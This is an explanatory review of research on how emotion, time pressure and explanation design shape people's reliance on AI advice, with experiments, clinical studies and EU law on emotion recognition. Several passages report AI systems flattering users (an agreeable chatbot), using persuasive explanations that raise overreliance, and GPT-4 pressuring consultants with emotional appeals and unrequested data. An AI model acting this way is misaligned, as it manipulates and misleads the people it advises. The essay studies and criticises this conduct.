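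Asking a hurried doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In an experiment where participants played doctors treating aliens, the half who copied the AI most were more accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered before seeing its advice (70%, up from 55%). The other half did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first.

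Swaroop and colleagues also asked about personality, the closest their study comes to emotion. People high in neuroticism, who tend to worry, copied the AI slightly less, if anything. This evidence is too weak to count against the prediction that anxious people take more advice, because the personality questionnaire was very short and the reported correlation of −0.28 doesn't match its p-value of 0.07. With 138 people, a correlation that strong would be highly significant. The questionnaire also measured people's general tendency to worry rather than how worried they were during the study.

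### Explanations with a clock or money at stake

In the alien study, everyone who got AI advice also got an explanation, so it can't show whether pressure changes the effect of explanations. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied both pressure and explanations. In it, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the same task that Schemmer and colleagues had used. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlighted words, and a third also read a justification written by ChatGPT. The AI was wrong about half the reviews.

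Each participant worked under three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for every correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

Without added pressure, people who read the written justifications relied on the AI more appropriately. They more often switched to correct advice and kept their own correct answers. A time limit cancelled this benefit, and both rates fell significantly. Haduong and Smith attribute the fall to anxiety, which they say led people to rush and rely on the AI. One participant admitted to just going along with it in the timed rounds.

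Time pressure seems to have made participants worse at telling right advice from wrong, not just more reliant on the AI. If they had simply followed it more, they should have switched to its correct advice more often, but they did so less often. A hurried reader may notice a paragraph's verdict and confident tone but miss the detail that would show whether it fits the review. The result needs repeating because each person judged only eight reviews under each scheme, with roughly two chances to correct their own mistake and two to resist the AI's.

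The researchers didn't measure anxiety, so it is also a guess. Participants averaged 20 seconds per review with the clock and 30 without it, which the researchers interpret as rushing with time to spare. But with an average of 30 seconds, many of the untimed reviews must have taken longer than the limit. A calm person would also have sped up, because it was a sensible way to protect the bonus.

The threat of losing money raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. In response, people spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, paying people more reduced overreliance.

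The difference is probably that a route through a maze is easy to check. ChatGPT wrote its justifications to fit whatever verdict the researchers gave it, and could have justified the opposite verdict just as fluently. Higher stakes make people willing to check an explanation, but that doesn't help when they have no way to check it.

### What professionals do at work

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how 27 pilots handled icing in a flight simulator. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, others had one that gave instructions, and a third group had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no display, particularly if the display gave instructions. A display that shows where the ice is resembles evidence about the case, which pilots can compare with how the aircraft is handling.

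Medical researchers are considering a similar idea, which is to give clinicians the AI's information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns support for time-critical medical events, cites an experiment on nutrition choices in which people thought harder when they got explanations alone than when they also got recommendations. But a trauma team may lack the time to think that people have when choosing meals online.

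Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while prescribing treatment in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look longer at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Doctors who said the explanations were more useful also didn't look at them any more or less than the others. The researchers didn't measure how stressed the doctors were.

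Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without explanations. Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly investigated the differences and worked the AI's results into their own judgements. Those in the other two departments mostly overrode the results or accepted them without much thought. This is good evidence that doctors at work don't always examine AI advice, but the researchers did not compare explained with unexplained advice or measure emotion.

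AI advice may soon reach doctors even earlier, before they have finished questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that suggested diagnoses during the questioning and reports a sign of overreliance. If hurried people stay close to the first answer they see, the middle of a consultation is a bad time to suggest a diagnosis.

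No published field study appears to measure emotion, vary explanations and score the accuracy of decisions together, partly because researchers can't ethically give real patients wrong advice on purpose. They could instead study the errors that AI systems already make. A hospital could show explanations on randomly chosen shifts, ask staff for a ten-second rating of how tense they feel, and compare their decisions with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. Tense staff are often also busy and tired, so the study would need to cover many shifts and record workload separately.

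### People who consult chatbots while distressed

Clinicians are trained to decide under pressure, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump at two in the morning has no such training, has no colleague to ask and strongly wants a particular answer. Little research measures how well such people decide. Many surveys measure whether users find chatbots comforting or trustworthy, but those ratings don't show whether users followed good advice or rejected bad advice.

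The best evidence on decisions comes from a study in which participants only imagined being ill. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted a language model and others used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them, partly because they left important details out of their messages.

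Nobody in that experiment had the symptoms, so it can't show how fear affects what people report. A frightened person might describe the lump more thoroughly or leave out the detail that frightens them most. In almost all the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the advice in advance, so emotion could change only how people responded to it. With a chatbot, emotion can also change what people ask, and therefore the advice they get.

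People can trust wrong medical answers even when they are calm. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or by an AI system, including some AI answers that doctors had rated inaccurate. Participants found the inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' and said they would probably follow them. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence of reliance than actual behavior, especially when they come from people who aren't ill.

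Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying real emotion by having people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the agreeable version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated its answers as better. Many participants were probably upset to some degree, since remembering a quarrel can make people angry, as the experiments on induced emotion assume. But the researchers varied the chatbot's agreement and not the participants' anger, and there was no correct answer to check the chatbot's advice against.

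There seems to be no comparable experiment on decisions about money or personal safety with people who are actually distressed. A debt adviser or telephone helpline could run one without causing distress, because its callers are already worried. The service could ask callers how anxious they feel, give them sound AI advice with or without reasons, and check a week later what they understood and did. Giving them deliberately wrong advice would be unacceptable, so the experiment would measure underreliance well but overreliance hardly at all.

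## Tests of systems that respond to users' feelings

Many designers hope that AI systems can respond to users' feelings. Some change the wording of an explanation, while others propose to detect the user's emotion and adapt the explanation to it. Another option is to change the order or pace of the decision for every user, regardless of emotion. Most tests of these ideas measured ratings or reliance, and few counted correct decisions.

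### Changing the wording

A language model can put the same reasons in almost any tone. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) compared neutral AI texts with formal, authoritative, casual, humorous and romantic ones in three online experiments with 845 people. Participants rated how much they wanted to watch seven invented films, how far they agreed with five controversial proposals such as compulsory school uniforms, or how likely ten defendants were to reoffend within two years. They rated the same items three times, first with no AI text, then with a neutral one, then with one in their assigned tone. One group in each experiment got a neutral text both times, which shows how much ratings shift through repetition alone.

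| Task | People | Effect of tone overall | Differences between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | None clear (p = 0.18) | Older people's ratings rose with the formal tone and fell with the romantic one |
| Proposals | 338 | Humour lowered agreement compared with neutral, formal and authoritative texts | None significant |
| Reoffending | 215 | None clear on estimates (p = 0.95), some on confidence | The authoritative tone seemed to shift women's estimates more than men's (p = 0.067) |

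Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older people more, but the evidence is weak. Their design allows 180 correlations between a tone's effect and a user's age or personality, and only the two with age in the film task (0.31 and −0.31) were significant. In the reoffending task, older people's estimates moved slightly less with formal and neutral texts, though this could be chance. They suggest that older people relied more on the AI. But they recorded only the size of each change, so a small change could also come from someone who had ignored the AI all along.

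None of these results shows whether a tone improved decisions. Judgements of films and controversial proposals have no correct answers, but the researchers could have scored people's estimates of reoffending for accuracy, since public data on similar defendants include many later arrests. Humour reduced agreement with one-sided texts, probably by making them seem less serious, which would help readers when the argument is bad but hurt them when it is good.

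Persuasion also depends on which arguments a text uses and how forceful they are. *User Compliance and Awareness towards Persuasive XAI* (Braca, Shahu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether users notice this rhetoric in explanations written by language models, and whether they comply. Users who notice pressure can discount it. Compliance, like the weight of advice, doesn't show whether the advice was correct.

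*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive paragraph explaining it. The model's predictions were right about 70% of the time. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether its prediction was right or wrong, and people's accuracy didn't clearly change. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

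As with the used cars, people who agree more often with an AI that is usually right should be slightly more accurate, even if their own judgement is no better. A gain that small is hard to detect with 40 people in each group.

Explanations can also include comfort. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people videos of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. Each person watched one situation three times. In one version the car gave only its status, in another it added a neutral reason ("rational"), and in the third it added the same reason with soothing, sympathetic words ("affective").

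On a five-point scale, affective explanations lowered perceived risk by 0.34 points compared with no explanation, and rational ones lowered it by 0.25. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Affective explanations produced more positive feelings than rational ones, by 0.18 points, but explanation style had no clear effect on satisfaction or willingness to use such a car.

Jin and colleagues did not measure decisions, and the videos may not have frightened anyone, since people rated hard braking as no riskier than following another car. Also, feeling less at risk is an improvement only if the car is safe. A passenger who may have to take the wheel needs to feel alarmed when something is going wrong.

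### Detecting a reaction and checking understanding

*Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, by Christian Schütze, Birte Richter and Britta Wrede, presents a detailed design for a system that adapts to emotion. The design keeps the lottery task and the on-screen agent Floka, and has five phases, numbered 0 to 4.

In phase 0, the user answers questions about risk and makes a first choice. In phase 1, Floka explains the features behind its advice one at a time while software monitors the user's face for sudden changes in arousal. If the software detects no such change, Floka moves on to the next feature. The threshold for a change is the one Richter and colleagues used in their experiment on understanding. The design also includes a smartwatch to measure heart rate, but the current software appears to use only the face.

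Phase 2 starts when a reaction is detected. Floka asks whether the user sees a problem with the explanation, and a language model then runs the conversation. It can repeat the reason, rephrase it, contrast it with something else or change the focus. Once the user understands the reason, phase 3 checks whether they accept it. For example, a woman may understand that Floka rated her as more cautious because of her gender, but object that this is based on outdated data. Floka should then show her what it would advise without using her gender, or give a counterfactual. She makes her final decision in phase 4.

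The order of these phases comes from research on how people in conversation check that they have understood each other before moving on. Its main strength is that it separates understanding from agreement. Schütze and colleagues say the user doesn't have to agree with the explanation, only to know enough to make a well-informed decision. The lottery experiments, by contrast, measured success mainly by how far people followed the advice.

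Asking only about reasons that cause a visible reaction is a weakness, because the system can miss most misunderstandings. By the estimates in the group's preprint, people misunderstood about 26% of reasons when they showed no reaction and 35% when they showed one. If a user reacted to three reasons out of ten, she would misunderstand about one of those three and about two of the other seven, which the system would skip. Asking a short question about every important reason would catch more misunderstandings and wouldn't need a camera.

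Schütze and colleagues also say that the system is meant to achieve the level of arousal at which people understand best. But it reacts only to sudden changes, so it would not respond to a bored user, and none of its phases is designed to raise or lower arousal.

The conversation in phase 2 brings a different risk, that a user who reacts because a reason is false might be talked out of a sound objection. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a loan-approval experiment that Gaole He and colleagues ran with 306 people, in which an assistant based on a language model gave persuasive explanations. The assistant raised people's trust in the AI, but it also increased overreliance.

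There is some evidence that this can happen even to experts. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when management consultants tried to check a language model's recommendations, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data they hadn't requested. Downes (2026) objects that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer, in which case defending its recommendations was legitimate. Both points limit what the study can show about current systems. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* proposes a safer design, in which the language model plays devil's advocate against the explanation.

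Schütze and colleagues leave the evaluation of their model to a future study. That study should compare the model with an ordinary explanation, and also include a second comparison group that gets the same number of questions at random moments. Without the second group, any benefit might come from the extra questions rather than their timing. If that group does equally well, using the emotion detector to time the questions has no added benefit.

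### A general architecture for monitoring and adjusting

*Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general design in which the user and the system build an explanation together. According to Lammert, a co-author, the system monitors signs of the user's understanding and emotional state, then adjusts its help, for example by rephrasing a statement or sending an emotional signal of its own. The authors call this adjustment *scaffolding*, a term from education for a teacher's temporary support for a learner.

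The design uses a loop from software engineering called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. For example, if a user pauses for a long time over the words "risk profile", the system records the pause (monitor), infers that the term may be unclear (analyse), chooses a plainer phrase (plan) and displays it (execute). It then stores the result as knowledge about this user and repeats the loop.

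The architecture shows where an emotion detector would fit, but not how to interpret a user's pause. The user may be confused, upset or reading carefully, and each calls for a different response. Lammert describes the architecture as primarily a descriptive proposal, so it gives no evidence that adapting to users improves their decisions.

### From a racing pulse to a decision

Suppose the man with the growth in his lung reads the AI's recommendation on a tablet while a wristband measures his pulse. His pulse was 72 while he filled in a form. It rises to 98 when he reads the second of ten reasons, that the growth has a ragged edge. The system asks whether he wants to continue, and he answers that he can't take it in.

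The system could cut the list to three reasons, which would leave him less to read. But if the false claim about thirty years of smoking is one of the seven it removes, he loses his best chance of catching an error. A shorter list is safer if it keeps the reasons he can check for himself, even when other reasons had more effect on the model's output.

It could also suggest a ten-minute break, since he has several days to decide. Afterwards it might ask whether a ragged edge makes cancer more or less likely, and whether anything on the list is wrong about him. The last question is probably the most useful, because it gives him a reason to compare the list with what he knows.

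| Step | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect agitation from the pulse | Heart rate rose more in anxious people than in happy ones | Whether it can identify one agitated person at the right moment |
| Shorten the explanation | Aroused people followed advice more with three reasons than with none | Whether they judged the advice better |
| Pause | Experiments on delay with people who were probably calm | Whether a break helps someone who is frightened |
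| Check understanding | Researchers have tested users' understanding after explanations | Whether asking during the explanation prevents mistakes |
| Ask what is wrong on the list | No direct test in the experiments described here | Whether frightened people would catch more errors |

No published experiment appears to test the whole sequence. The combination could fail even if each step worked alone. For example, a false alarm from the wristband might make a calm patient worry that something is wrong.

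### Changing the procedure for everyone

A system doesn't need to detect emotion if the same change helps both calm and frightened people. *Cognitive forcing* means arranging a decision so that the user has to think before accepting advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions on 199 people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Depending on the version, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

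Together, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Both results raise concerns about using these designs with frightened people, who may have little attention to spare and may abandon a system that makes them work harder.

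Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also seemed to limit copying in the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, but that experiment tested time pressure, not fear. An anxious person might cling to a poor first answer, or doubt it so much that deciding first has no effect.

Tim Miller (2023) argued for giving people evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In the clinic, the system would present the ragged edge as evidence for a biopsy now and the small risk of a collapsed lung as evidence against it, without giving the man a recommendation he could simply follow.

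Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea by giving people who were estimating house prices evidence on both sides instead of a recommendation. This increased accuracy and reduced reliance compared with giving a recommendation, but slightly increased underreliance. The study is better evidence than most in this area because it measured whether decisions were correct. But weighing evidence on both sides takes attention, and a terrified patient may want someone to tell him what to do. Some patients would then ask the doctor for a recommendation, so an experiment in a clinic would also need to record the doctor's advice.

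Delay seems the simplest measure. It gives people time to think, but it can also make the AI seem to be thinking. Lammert describes a laboratory experiment she ran with Anastasia Lebedeva and colleagues (2023), in which people relied more on an AI system that took longer to respond, both in tasks that people can do by intuition and in tasks that need analysis. A designer who adds a delay to reduce overreliance could therefore increase it, especially if the screen suggests that the AI is working hard.

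Extra time doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the paragraphs appeared word by word and people couldn't answer until the text had finished, yet they were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. The length of the delay probably also matters for emotion. Thirty seconds is unlikely to calm a man who fears cancer, while a night at home might help him or might keep him awake.

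No study appears to have tested any of these measures with both right and wrong advice on people whose emotions were induced or measured. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could frighten half the participants and count correct decisions under four conditions. Each participant would either decide before seeing the advice, see evidence without a recommendation, wait, or get ordinary advice. If deciding first helped frightened people as much as calm ones, there would be much less need to detect who was frightened.

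### Errors, compliance and privacy

Critics of adaptive systems object that software can't read emotions reliably. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on facial expressions and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. But a system that only asks whether something is unclear doesn't need to identify the emotion. Asking unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, which is less harmful than mistakenly hiding half the explanation, because the hidden half might contain the reason the user needed.

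Even questions become a nuisance if most of them are unnecessary. Suppose 10 of 100 reasons trouble a user, and the detector asks a question after seven of these and after 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of its 25 questions are unnecessary, and users may learn to dismiss them all without reading them, including the seven that matter. A button marked "I need a moment" would avoid this problem, but only for people who notice that they are upset and are willing to admit it.

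A second worry is that calming people may also make them compliant. A lender could use soothing words to get a borrower to accept a loan he is right to worry about. In the experiments by Okoso and colleagues, 61 participants said they feared that adjusting an explanation's tone could manipulate people or introduce bias. Lammert's instruction to stay neutral raises the same concern, because its reported benefit was that angry people followed advice more.

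Leaving people upset may also be risky. If the disputed experiments on anxiety are right, frightened people already accept too much bad advice, and calming them could help them reject it. By including wrong advice in their tests, designers can find out whether calming people makes them more or less likely to accept it.

Telling users that an interface is trying to persuade them may protect them. *Explainability as a psychological inoculation* describes an online experiment on gambling with 240 people in the UK, in which this disclosure made people more aware of the risks and more resistant to persuasion. Resistance is useful in gambling, where persuasion mainly serves the operator, but a patient who becomes suspicious of all kindness might also reject a correct recommendation.

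Monitoring feelings also intrudes on privacy. A reading of fear could interest an insurer, and a false reading of anger could stay in a patient's medical records. Processing the data on the patient's device and deleting it immediately would reduce these risks, as would letting him switch the monitoring off. But a frightened patient may agree to wear the wristband because he thinks refusing would annoy his doctor, so consent in a clinic protects him less than it seems to.

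### EU law on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as data from a person's face, voice or heartbeat. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

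The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly in its non-binding guidelines. A medical device that uses emotion recognition for treatment could qualify, but an employer's general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout could not. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that only detects when a pilot is tired.

These rules affect Lammert's suggested uses for regulating emotion, which include air traffic control and clinical care. An employer could give staff a written instruction to stay objective without having to detect their emotions. A system that used a camera to infer an air traffic controller's anger would need the safety exception, and the employer would have to show that the system was necessary for safety and not just useful for managing staff.

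The workplace ban wouldn't protect the man in the clinic, because he is a patient, not an employee or a student. Outside the banned settings, the Act still classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires anyone using such a system to tell the people exposed to it. Data protection law also applies, with stricter conditions for health data. If the clinic used a camera, it would have to make sure the system didn't infer the emotions of the doctor sitting beside the patient.

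The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred only from what someone writes, because the Commission doesn't treat the content of a text as biometric data. An employer's chatbot could therefore infer from a worker's messages that she is anxious and soften its explanations without breaching the ban, though data protection law would still apply.
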